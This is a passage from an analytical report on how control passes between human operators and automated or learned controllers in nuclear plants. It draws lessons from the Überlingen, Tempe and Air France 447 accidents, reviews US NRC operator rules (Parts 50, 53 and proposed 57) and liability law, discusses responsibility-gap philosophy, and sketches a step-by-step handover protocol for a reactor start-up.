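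| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the crew to climb faster | – |
| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. One of the Tupolev's pilots, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The airline's manual prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The BFU thought the crew would have followed the TCAS instruction if the controller had not spoken first.

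The controller knew nothing about the TCAS instructions. He thought he had solved the problem and moved to a neighbouring workstation to handle another aircraft. He should have acted a minute earlier to keep the two aircraft the required distance apart, but he was working alone while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had removed the visual conflict alert from his screen, and he did not realise it was missing. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision and tried to phone him, but could not get through.

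A plant with an AI adviser, a human supervisor and automatic protection could face the same conflict. Another source of good advice makes a crew safer only if everyone knows in advance which source to follow when they disagree.

### Tempe: a safety driver who was not watching

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour along a road in Tempe, Arizona, when its sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car hit her 5.6 seconds later. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened in those 5.6 seconds.

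The software classified the woman crossing the road variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and so lost track of where she was going. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as designed, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The designers relied on the driver to take over during that second, but the car did not alert the driver.

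She had been looking down towards the centre console for most of the six seconds before the impact, which killed the pedestrian. She looked up about one second before the impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Without the one-second delay, the software would still have braked too late. Its braking could not exceed 7 metres per second squared, or increase faster than 5 metres per second cubed:

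time to reach full permitted braking = 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds

The car had only 1.2 seconds left. When a collision was unavoidable within these limits, the software did not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off when driving the car because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. In Volvo's simulations, reported by the NTSB, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the event and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on a rule for which braking command takes priority, so both systems could run together.

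Uber had also replaced its two-person crews with single drivers about five months earlier. The NTSB named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's weak oversight and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. She had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. The laboratory finding that people monitor reliable machines poorly makes her inattention less surprising, though many other drivers presumably did watch the road.

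### A fast response is not yet control

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had alerted the driver that its automation was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. She would have looked like a good safety driver if Uber had judged her readiness by that response.

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, whose average takeover times had a mean of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They responded faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. The averages don't show how long the slowest drivers took, and times varied more between drivers where the average was longer.

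With the 2.7-second average, it is possible to estimate what an attentive driver could have done in Tempe. The car was travelling at 19.8 metres a second and could brake at about 9 metres per second squared:

stopping distance = 19.8 × 2.7 + 19.8² / (2 × 9) ≈ 75 metres

The pedestrian was about 107 metres away when the sensors first detected her, so a driver who responded then would have stopped about 30 metres short of her. The NTSB likewise found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late to help a driver with an average response time.

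But takeover time measures only the first action, such as touching the brake or turning the wheel. The pilot of Air France 447 responded almost immediately, but the aircraft was outside its safe range of flight in less than a minute. The Lion Air first officer accepted control within six seconds but never had effective control of the aircraft. A takeover is complete when the process is back within its limits and stays there, and the person knows what it is likely to do next. A control room operator who presses the right button within three seconds of an alarm may have met only the first of these conditions, or neither.

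### Driver assistance and cars without drivers

Ordinary driver-assistance systems create a similar problem, because they steer and brake while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. It found that Autopilot did too little to check that drivers were paying attention, given how freely they could use it. In many of the crashes it examined, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in time to respond.

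The NTSB's Tempe investigation also found that federal guidance offered no way to evaluate an automated driving system, and that Arizona's poor oversight of testing contributed to the crash.

Waymo's driverless taxis avoid handing control to anyone inside the car. If the software can't handle a situation, it is supposed to slow the car and stop somewhere safe. Remote staff can advise the software, but passengers have no duty to take over.

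Waymo's own published safety comparisons show far fewer injury crashes for its driverless cars than for human drivers. This is good evidence that a machine can drive without a standby driver. But because the comparisons don't include cars that hand over to people, they can't show how much of the benefit comes from avoiding handovers.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept operating on city streets.

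A driverless car can make a safe stop only if its software detects that it needs one. If the software classifies a closed road as open, nothing triggers a stop or a request for help, however good the stopping procedure is. This is the same failure as the missed fallback trigger in the nuclear analysis, except that there is no driver in the car to notice it.

### What carries over to a nuclear plant

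The driver in Tempe had at most 5.6 seconds to respond, and the Air France crew had under a minute before recovery became much harder. Those times don't apply to nuclear safety systems, which generally have to manage a fast fault without human help for about 30 minutes. The accidents are more comparable to everyday control of a plant, where an operator may have as little time as the crew at Arkansas did.

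The crew of Air France 447 took a stable aircraft out of its safe range, and more time would not necessarily have saved the flight. The operators at Three Mile Island similarly cut back cooling that was working. Both crews acted quickly because they misunderstood the state of the system. A plant can reduce this risk by making it safe for operators to do nothing at first, and by giving them a procedure that keeps the process steady before they have diagnosed the fault.

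The evidence on crew size applies better to nuclear plants. The Zurich control centre left one controller working at night because traffic was light. After a tablet simplified the second person's task, Uber cut its test-car crews from two people to one, which let it run more cars. In both cases the second person was missing when the work became difficult, whereas Rancho Seco had more staff on shift than the rules required. The designers of a highly automated reactor will be under similar pressure to reduce its crew. But extra people need to know what has happened so far. The Air France captain was the most experienced pilot on board, but he had less than three minutes after he arrived and could not work out what the others had been doing.

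Nuclear operators do much of their training in simulators, which should give them an advantage over pilots who had never practised flying by hand at high altitude. The advantage disappears if the simulator leaves out the function that fails. Lion Air's pilots could not have practised recognising MCAS as the cause, because nobody had told them about it. A nuclear crew could likewise be unable to practise recognising a new behaviour that their AI controller acquired when it was retrained.

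The biggest difference is probably that nuclear plants have separate protection systems. MCAS could act on one faulty sensor, whereas the reactor protection systems described earlier need two channels to agree. Uber switched off a working emergency brake to prevent interference, while nuclear engineers keep control and protection separate for much the same reason. That separation can still fail when both depend on the same measurement. On Air France 447, blocked probes disabled the autopilot and the computers' normal stall protection at the same time. Some nuclear plants have the same weakness because their neutron detectors serve both control and protection, so nuclear designers should worry about this aviation failure most.

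A reactor is harder to stop safely than a car but easier than an aircraft. A car on a city street can usually pull over, while an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. A reactor trip stops the chain reaction within seconds, but a core that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces roughly 30 megawatts an hour later and roughly 15 after a day. If an AI controller's fallback is to trip the reactor, another controller must be ready to remove this heat. At Fukushima's Unit 1, the isolation condenser was supposed to remove it, but the condenser's valves had closed.

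## Who is responsible when control is shared with a machine?

At an American nuclear plant, the law decides part of this in advance by specifying who may operate the controls. The main rules for the commercial reactors now running are in section 50.54 of the federal nuclear regulations, paragraphs (i) to (m):

- Paragraph (i), as the NRC publishes it, forbids the company that holds the plant's licence to let anyone except a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate the controls. Trainees and people loading fuel may do so under supervision. The company must also keep retraining and re-examining its operators.
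- Under paragraph (j), people may operate other equipment that could affect the reactor's power only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.
- Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running.
- Under paragraph (l), the company must name senior operators to direct the others.
- Paragraph (m) sets minimum numbers. A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on site, and a senior operator must always be in the control room.

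The eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, defines controls as equipment whose manipulation "directly affects the reactivity or power level of the reactor". Control rods clearly qualify. A feedwater valve affects power less directly, so it probably falls under paragraph (j).

These rules allow a machine to move the rods, and American plants have had automatic rod control for decades. In effect, the rules treat the controller as part of the plant and the licensed operator as the person using it. The "knowledge and consent" requirement is harder to apply to a learned controller. An operator who puts a conventional feedwater controller in automatic knows roughly what it will do. But if the supplier retrained a learned controller last week, the operator may be consenting to behaviour that nobody in the control room has seen.

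A licensed operator on shift "carries out and is responsible for the duties" of the position, according to the same regulations. eCFR's *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* makes the licence non-transferable and limits it to the controls it specifies. An operator who switches to automatic therefore gives the task to the controller but keeps the licence and its duties.

### Part 53: plants that need no help from operators

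The NRC's newer rules, Part 53, cover reactors of any type and size. They became final on 30 March 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

Part 53 divides plants into two classes. An "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" may need its staff to act to limit an accident, so it must employ operators whom the NRC has licensed individually. At a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", the design limits accidents without human action, and the plant can use generally licensed reactor operators instead. A general licence covers everybody in a class who meets its conditions. The company trains and examines these operators itself and sends the NRC their names once a year.

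The new rules also loosen the link between the operator and the equipment. Under Part 50, anyone operating equipment that could affect reactor power needs the consent of an operator at the controls. Under eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, an operator only has to be monitoring the plant's conditions at the time. Even this requirement lapses during load following, when a reactor changes its power to match demand. The rules allow load following if at least one of these can immediately refuse a demand that would be unsafe or that the equipment cannot meet:

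- an automatic protection system set to act earlier than the safety analysis requires;
- an automated control system;
- an operator.

Under this section, one means of refusing demand from the grid is enough. A company could let that demand set the reactor's power all night, with only an automated control system able to refuse it, and the section would not require an operator to be watching. Its wording doesn't distinguish a conventional controller from a learned one, although the company would still have to show that the plant was safe.

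Only people can authorise a departure from the rules. In an emergency, the company may break a licence condition if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no permitted action would clearly do as well, but a senior operator or generally licensed operator must approve the action first. An AI controller that calculated that the safest action was forbidden would therefore need a person's approval, which may take longer than the action itself.

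### Part 57: reactors with nobody on site

In May 2026 the NRC proposed further rules for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. *Proposed Part 57* would let companies include design features and programmes for running a reactor remotely or autonomously.

As far as public announcements show, Part 57 was still a proposal in early December 2026. A presidential order had set a 23 November deadline for the final rule, but in September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, using the NRC's schedule, listed it for 26 January 2027. In late October the NRC finished a different rule, on using test data from government reactors, which *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations under the order. The rules for existing plants may change too. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments*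 (2026) lists another planned rule that would amend Part 50 and the operator licensing rules in Part 55.

To qualify for Part 57, a reactor could contain at most 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium. The company would also have to show that a broad range of accidents would not expose anyone in the area open to the public to more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026) explains that this limit would also determine who can run the plant. If doses would stay below 1 rem without any operator action, the plant is "operator-independent" and can use generally licensed operators. Otherwise it is "operator-dependent", and its operators need individual licences, medical examinations and an examination approved by the NRC.

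This test is about whether the plant needs an operator's help. It is less clear how the test accounts for operators who do harm, as those at Three Mile Island did by cutting back the emergency cooling. In *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), the NRC writes that it doesn't expect operators at operator-independent plants to have much influence on radiological safety. That may well be true of a small reactor with passive cooling, but designers would have to check what happens if somebody switches equipment off, as well as if nobody does anything. The limit also applies only to accidents, so a plant that passes still needs somebody to manage its used fuel and routine releases.

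The NRC would give generally licensed operators the same emergency authority as they have under Part 53, because it cannot predict every situation. That is a good reason, but these operators would have little practice to prepare them for using this authority in situations nobody had foreseen. They would not need medical examinations or training on a full simulator, and the NRC accepts that they might go for very long periods without moving the reactor's controls by hand.

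Remote operation also affects who counts as plant staff. The NRC's limits on working hours currently apply to people who maintain a plant on site or direct work there. The proposal would extend them to people who operate or maintain a plant's important equipment from a remote control station. It would also extend the plant's programme for detecting drug use, alcohol use and fatigue to people who make safety decisions off site. An operator-independent plant could write its own version of that programme.

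Much about remote operation remains undecided. The NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operations, among other matters, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. The NRC's *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026) lists both among the issues the agency expects to face, along with alternatives to the minimum crews in paragraph (m). Another problem could arise if one remote crew oversees several reactors that run the same learned controller. A condition the controller has not learned to handle, such as unusually cold weather, might then produce several takeover requests at once.

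| | Part 50 | Part 53 | Part 57 (proposed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main use | Large water-cooled reactors | Reactors of any type and size | Microreactors and others with similar risks |
| Who may operate the controls | Individually licensed operators | Individually licensed operators, or generally licensed ones if the plant needs no human action to limit accidents | Individually licensed operators, or generally licensed ones if accidents stay below 1 rem without human action |
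| Size of crew | Fixed minimum numbers | Set by the plant's approved staffing plan | Set by the plant's staffing plan |
| Load following | Needs an operator's knowledge and consent | A machine alone may have the power to refuse unsafe demands | A machine alone may have the power to refuse unsafe demands |

### Britain and Canada

Britain leaves more of the decision to the company, since ONR does not license individual reactor operators. The standard conditions in every British nuclear site licence require the company to appoint suitably qualified and experienced people, and condition 26 allows operations that may affect safety only under their control and supervision. Canada is closer to the United States, since the CNSC certifies control room operators and shift managers individually.

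If an AI controlled a plant's feedwater, an American inspector could begin by checking that a licensed operator was at the controls. A British inspector could ask who was controlling and supervising the AI, and why the company considered that person qualified. The British question is more useful here, because someone can hold a valid licence and be at the controls without knowing what the latest version of the software does. But the British approach relies more on the company's own judgement of its staff, and a company that has just paid for an AI controller has a reason to judge them leniently.

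### Guidance that assumes a person

Detailed guidance can implicitly assign work to people. In October 2024, the Southwest Research Institute finished an assessment for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of how well the NRC's regulatory framework would cope with AI. The assessment found possible gaps in 71 of the NRC's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists eight categories of gaps, the first of which is "implied manual actions".

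The name suggests guidance that assumes a person will do a job. Suppose a guide tells a plant to "confirm that the valve has closed". Its writers may have pictured an operator who looks at an indicator, notices that the flow hasn't stopped and becomes suspicious. A program could confirm the same thing by reading the valve's position signal, which would satisfy the guide's wording but not its purpose. If the signal was wrong, the plant might have no one whose job it was to notice. The damper at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant had the reverse problem, because the written procedures treated the change of ventilation as automatic when it needed a person.

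Another category is "habitability conditions under autonomous operations". For example, guidance on keeping a control room's air breathable makes little sense for a reactor with no control room, but if the plant's fallback is to send people in, they will still need breathable air.

By September 2025, an NRC working group considering how to address the gaps preferred guidance to regulation. The options it favored ranged from an internal desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide covering all uses of AI. It ranked a new rule among the less desirable options, along with revising the guides one by one, relying on professional AI standards and doing nothing. It recommended starting with specific uses that are close to deployment, such as online monitoring, and asked the industry whether the NRC or companies should write the guidance.

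This order of work is sensible for an agency whose plants mostly use AI to search documents. However, the topics proposed for the guidance were all technical: data quality, tests for rare events, fail-safe design and the checking of computations. None of them determines which person takes over a duty when a program stops performing it.

In a joint 2024 paper, the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States wrote that once a machine makes decisions, the human "may or may not be responsible" for its behaviour, and that this could have profound effects on the licensing of reactor operators. They did not say whether the human should be responsible, and the paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance.

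The meaning of the remark depends on which of the four senses of responsibility the regulators had in mind. If they meant the task, the remark is plainly true, since a controller in automatic does the work. If they meant answerability, it is a problem, because an operator can hardly accept a shift without knowing whether it includes answering for the AI. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also point out that reactor operators can memorise a conventional logic circuit and tell when it is malfunctioning, but usually can't do this with an AI. The regulators advise developers to decide how control passes to the person, and when and how it can go back. A plant that follows this advice would have to state in its procedures who is responsible, including how much supervision of the AI is part of the operator's job.

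### Who pays after an accident

The rules on compensation are much more settled. The two main international treaties on nuclear liability, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, make the plant's operator, meaning the company rather than the person at the panel, liable for nuclear damage to other people. Claimants have to show that the nuclear accident caused their damage, but not that anyone was at fault. The company must have insurance or other funds ready to pay.

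Claimants cannot normally sue anyone except the company that runs the plant. If a learned controller lost control of the cooling while its supervisor thought the controller was working, the company would owe the same compensation as if a drunk operator had caused the accident. A responsibility gap therefore does not affect whether victims are compensated.

American law has a similar effect but works differently. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, people may sue a supplier or contractor, but the plant's insurance covers whoever is liable. In a sufficiently serious accident, the defendants also give up the right to argue that they were not at fault. Each site with large reactors carries $500 million of insurance. If damages exceeded that, all the companies with large reactors would contribute to a pool, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims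 and legal costs after Three Mile Island.

Many countries cap what the company has to pay under these arrangements, and the current version of the Paris Convention allows a cap as low as €700 million. Compensation for Fukushima has exceeded 10 trillion yen, many times that amount, and TEPCO needed the Japanese government's help to pay it.

Nuclear liability laws also protect suppliers. In 2016 a Tokyo court rejected a claim against GE, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the Fukushima reactors, because Japanese law makes the plant's operating company alone liable. Under the Paris Convention, the operating company can recover money from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it, or from an individual who caused the damage on purpose. An AI developer might therefore pay nothing for an accident that its controller caused, unless its contract with the operating company included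 such a clause. The protection is reasonable, since few companies would sell even a valve to a nuclear plant if one sale could bankrupt them. However, it makes the amount a company pays weak evidence of whether it did something wrong.

### Ten seconds before a trip

Suppose a learned controller runs the feedwater system at a large American plant, and a feedwater pump begins to fail. For 40 minutes, the controller compensates by opening a valve further, and the water level stays normal. Once the valve is fully open, the level starts to drop. The controller requests a takeover, and ten seconds later the reactor trips.

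The operator on duty was discussing a procedure with a colleague and missed the takeover request. The trip works as designed, and nobody receives any radiation. The plant loses a day's output, worth about $1.2 million for a 1,000-megawatt plant at $50 a megawatt-hour. In its report, the company gives the cause as "operator failed to respond to takeover request".

Two months earlier, the supplier had retrained the controller. The old version would have alerted operators that it needed help about four minutes before the trip. The plant's tests confirmed that the new version kept the water level within limits, but nobody compared how much warning the two versions gave.

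For those ten seconds there was a responsibility gap, because the controller could no longer hold the level and the operator had not yet started to. It is less clear whether there was also an accountability gap. The liability rules don't settle the question, because they cover only damage to outsiders and there was none.

The time-reliability formula, with the same invented values as before, gives some idea of what the company was expecting:

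share of crews that respond within 10 seconds = Φ[ln(10/60)/0.6] ≈ 0.14 percent

About one crew in 700 would have responded in time. It is hard to blame somebody for failing at that.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held accountable for a machine only if they know enough about what it will do and can control it. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer is accountable for faults and the user for misuse. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict or control what it does. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can be held accountable for them. He called this a responsibility gap, although he was describing a gap in accountability.

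His argument does not fit this case very well. The supplier's engineers may not have been able to predict how the new version would move the valve, but they could still have seen that an operator needs more than ten seconds, and they could have measured before delivery how much notice the new version gave. The argument would be stronger if the controller had kept learning at the plant and had gradually begun to signal for help later, without anyone approving the change. Even then, somebody would have decided to let it keep learning in service.

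Several philosophers have used this last point to deny that AI creates a new responsibility gap. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), argue that a harm from such a machine is either nobody's fault, as some accidents are, or the indirect fault of the people who designed, built or regulated it. They think we should worry instead about a "control gap", where the machine controls its behaviour less well than it should. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a related argument about military robots in 2016. Regulators can set a tolerable rate of failure, as they do for bridges and medicines. If a product stays within that rate, its failures may be nobody's fault, but if it exceeds the rate, whoever built or approved it is to blame.

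The critics have the stronger argument in this case. The ten seconds were a control gap, and the obvious people to question are those who approved the new version without checking how much notice it gave. They may have a partial excuse, because nobody had set a minimum. The practical weakness of the critics' position is that "indirect fault" can be spread over a supplier's engineers, a purchasing manager and a test team, each of whom did a reasonable job of a small part. Large organisations had this problem long before AI, as the history of Chernobyl's control rods shows.

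In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility that can be missing, which people often treat as one.

| Gap | What is missing | In this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame for the harm | Probably a small gap: the operator does not deserve it, and the people who approved the new version deserve some |
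| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain to the people affected why it happened | A real gap if no one can say why the new version waited so long |
| Public accountability | An institution that has to give the public an explanation | Little or no gap: American plants have to report such trips to the NRC |
| Active responsibility | People who know in advance what they are supposed to prevent, and are able and willing to do it | The largest gap: the supplier and the plant could each assume that the other had checked the notice |

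Active responsibility has to exist before the event, while blame and public explanations come after it. If either the supplier or the plant had known that checking the notice was its job, the operator might have had four minutes. The active responsibility gap is the most useful of the four for a nuclear plant, because it describes how an unclear duty in an office can later leave nobody controlling a safety function. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy includes making sure that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and accepts that they will answer for it.

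The company's report did name somebody. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares them to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Two of her main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

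Other cases support her. The driver in Tempe pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors had decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. After Chernobyl, a Soviet court convicted five of the plant's staff and a state inspector, but none of the reactor's designers. But the investigators at Rancho Seco mainly blamed the equipment, so the pattern is not inevitable. The nearest human is also sometimes at fault. The Tempe driver had been looking away from the road, and if the feedwater operator had ignored a request for ten minutes, the company's report would have been fair.

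Licensing makes operators easier to blame. The NRC can suspend an operator's licence, but the engineer who retrains a controller has no comparable licence. The operator's name is also in the shift log, while the decision about how much notice operators get before a transfer of control may not appear anywhere.

Blaming the wrong person can also cause the next loss of control, because companies fix the problems identified in their reports. Suppose this company halves its operators' median response time through extra training, which would be an exceptional improvement. The same formula gives the results of this training and of restoring the old notice.

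| What the company changes | Share of crews that respond in time |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.14% |
| Operators respond twice as fast | 3% |
| Controller gives four minutes' notice again | 99% |

About 97 in 100 crews would still be too late after the training. It might also teach operators that they will be blamed for any request they miss, and some would then take over from the controller whenever it did something unfamiliar, even when it was right.

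## How can a handover be designed so that every function keeps a controller?

In the feedwater example, nobody had decided how much warning an operator should get, so retraining could cut it from four minutes to ten seconds without anyone noticing. Handover designers have to settle details like this in advance. Mascherona and colleagues call for structured takeover protocols, redundancy and fail-safes, but don't write a protocol. The next case they propose, an automated reactor start-up, needs both automation and human oversight.

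An ordinary start-up contains several handovers. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes a start-up of a pressurized water reactor. The coolant pumps and the fuel's decay heat warm the coolant to 557°F. Operators calculate where the control rods should be when the chain reaction becomes self-sustaining, then withdraw the rods manually until it does. If the reaction becomes self-sustaining while the rods are still too far in, the operators fully reinsert all the control rods, add boron to the coolant to absorb neutrons, and try again. Otherwise they raise the power in stages and connect the generator to the grid. Rod control stays manual until the turbine reaches about 15 percent of full load.

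Suppose a learned controller takes over at this point and controls the reactor until it reaches full power. No plant is known to do this, although *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* mentions research in which a trained program switched coolant pumps and steam generators on and off during a start-up.

The rods do little from here on, because operators of this design keep them almost fully withdrawn at power. Rising power weakens the reaction, and operators offset this by slowly diluting the boron in the coolant with clean water. The learned controller therefore needs to control the dilution as well as the rods. One operator still sets the turbine's load. A second adjusts the feedwater valves by hand until a conventional automatic controller takes them over, in a separate handover soon afterwards.

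### A table of duties

Designers can begin by writing down who controls each safety function before, during and after the transfer. Each cell below gives the controller, the information it needs and the fallback, in that order.

| Safety function | Before | During | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor power | Reactor operator; power, coolant temperature, rod positions, boron; stop raising power, then trip | Reactor operator; the same, plus the learned controller's intended first move; cancel the transfer | Learned controller; the same readings, plus the planned turbine load; reactor operator, then trip |
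| Cooling | Second operator; steam-generator level, steam flow, feedwater flow; auxiliary feedwater | Second operator; the same, plus notice of the transfer; auxiliary feedwater | Second operator, then the automatic feedwater controller; the same readings; manual control, then auxiliary feedwater |
| Containment | Shift supervisor; building pressure, positions of isolation valves; automatic isolation | Shift supervisor; the same; automatic isolation | Shift supervisor; the same; automatic isolation |
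| Radiation exposure | Radiation protection staff; radiation levels, who is in the building; clear the area | Radiation protection staff; the same, plus notice of the transfer; clear the area | Radiation protection staff; the same, plus the planned power; clear the area |
| Waste water | Reactor operator; water added, level in the holding tank; stop the dilution | Reactor operator; the same; stop the dilution | Learned controller; water added; high-level alarm |

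Every cell has an entry, but the last one leaves out a task. When clean water enters the coolant system, it pushes out an equal amount of slightly radioactive coolant, which goes to a holding tank. The operator used to check that the tank had room. The learned controller records how much water it has added, but it doesn't receive the tank's level and can't switch to another tank.

A rough calculation shows when this would matter. According to the manual, about a third of the coolant system's volume, or 30,000 gallons, already goes to the tanks during heating, because the water expands and operators partly drain the pressurizer. The system then holds the equivalent of about 60,000 gallons of cold water. If the clean water mixes evenly, the amount needed to reduce the boron from one concentration to another is:

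clean water = 60,000 × ln(starting boron / final boron)

Suppose the controller has to reduce the boron from 1,200 parts per million to 1,000, which takes 60,000 × ln(1.2), or about 11,000 gallons. If the tank has room for only 8,000, it will be full when the boron reaches about 1,050. At 120 gallons a minute, the most this plant normally lets out, the tank takes 67 minutes to fill, so the transfer would look successful for over an hour.

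### How to find the gap

The last row of the table lists the tank level in the second column but not in the third. An attentive reader might notice the omission here, but nobody should count on that in a table for a whole plant, with perhaps a hundred rows.

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) extends STPA to controllers that share a process. For two controllers and two actions, it covers all 16 combinations of who does what, and the orders in which the controllers can start and stop, such as one ending its action before the other has begun.

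In the start-up, the two actions are adding clean water and keeping room in the tank. Each might be done by the operator, the learned controller, both or neither, which gives 16 combinations. In three of them, somebody adds water while nobody keeps room in the tank. The analyst then checks whether the design rules these three out. It doesn't, because the operator stops watching the tank when handing over the dilution, and the learned controller never starts watching it.

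With two controllers, the number of combinations is 4 to the power of the number of actions, so ten actions give about a million. Kopeikin and colleagues wrote an algorithm to keep this manageable and automate part of the search. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* applied the full method to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, and found causes of accidents that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. That is encouraging, but it is one case from another industry. The method also can't find a gap in an action that nobody listed. An analyst would learn about the tank by following the water through the pipes, but would probably miss it by studying only the control panel.

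Telling the operator to keep watching the tank would be a weak repair, because the operator no longer decides when to dilute and would have to remember a duty that seldom needs attention. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing a plant's human-factors work, warns against relying too much on procedures and similar measures to make up for weaknesses in a modified plant's design. It would be better to have a fixed device stop the dilution when the tank is nearly full, and to put the waste operator in charge of the tanks, with advance notice of how much water is coming. The last cell then reads "Waste operator; tank level, planned dilution; automatic stop".

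This repair affects the first row of the table. If the dilution stops while the turbine's load is still rising, the coolant cools and the learned controller withdraws the rods to compensate. The rods are already almost fully withdrawn, so the controller soon can't withdraw them any further. The device therefore also has to stop the increase in turbine load and show the reactor operator why.

### The transfer, step by step

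With the duties settled, the designers can specify the transfer itself. For the start-up, it could work like this:

1. The trigger is a turbine load of 15 percent, with the average coolant temperature within 1°F of its target. The Westinghouse procedure already uses both conditions for conventional automatic rod control. A learned controller needs a third, that the plant's state lies within the range in which engineers have tested it.
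2. The operator requests the transfer and names each thing to be transferred: "Rods and boron dilution to the controller."
3. The operator and the control-room computer put together a statement of the plant's state. It covers power, temperature, rod positions, boron, the planned turbine load and the room left in the tank, as well as any equipment out of service and any change still under way.
4. The learned controller accepts only if its own readings agree with the statement. It displays its intended first move, and the operator confirms that the move makes sense.
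5. The command switches over, and the operator checks the actual mode. The rod drives and the dilution valve each report which controller they are obeying. The position of the switch on the panel is not enough.
6. The operator releases control by saying so aloud, and a colleague repeats it. Until then, the operator stands ready to take the rods back.
7. If acceptance doesn't come within two minutes, or if any check fails, the operator keeps control and stops raising power.

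The second and fifth steps would probably have prevented the event at Arkansas, where a technician asked about "ICS" and nobody looked at the rod control station. The sixth is needed because, if the operator walks away as soon as the controller accepts, a jammed switch leaves the rods with no controller, even though the operator thinks the transfer worked and the controller has recorded it as complete.

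Only one set of commands can reach the rods at a time, so keeping the operator on standby doesn't create double control. The earlier signal-matching techniques prevent a jump when control switches.

Control should pass to the AI at one threshold and return to the operator at another. NRC researchers Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes (2020) point out in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* that a reading that drifts back and forth across a single threshold could change the division of work every few seconds. If the learned controller takes over at 15 percent load, the operator might be asked to take control back at 12 percent. A display should also show who is currently responsible for what, as existing NRC guidance recommends.

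The fourth step is the weakest, because people tire of checking something that is nearly always right. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, uses evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear work to argue that experts check less when they use an accurate AI system, and then become less likely to notice its errors. Stein writes about safety reviews, but an operator who has confirmed 200 sensible first moves may well confirm the next one without reading it. Designers could have the operator predict the move before seeing it, which is harder to do without thinking than confirming it.

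Training could include false statements too. American airport screeners get practice trials mixed in with real bags, to keep them alert for items they almost never see. Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, that a language model could give operators good and bad advice at random so that they have to stay involved. This would be a good simulator exercise, but in a real control room somebody might follow the bad advice.

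### Keeping control until somebody accepts

During the start-up, the old controller can easily keep control because it is a competent operator who already controls the rods. Transferring control from the learned controller to the operator is harder. Suppose the plant has reached 60 percent power when the learned controller detects that it can't maintain control much longer and signals the operator to take over.

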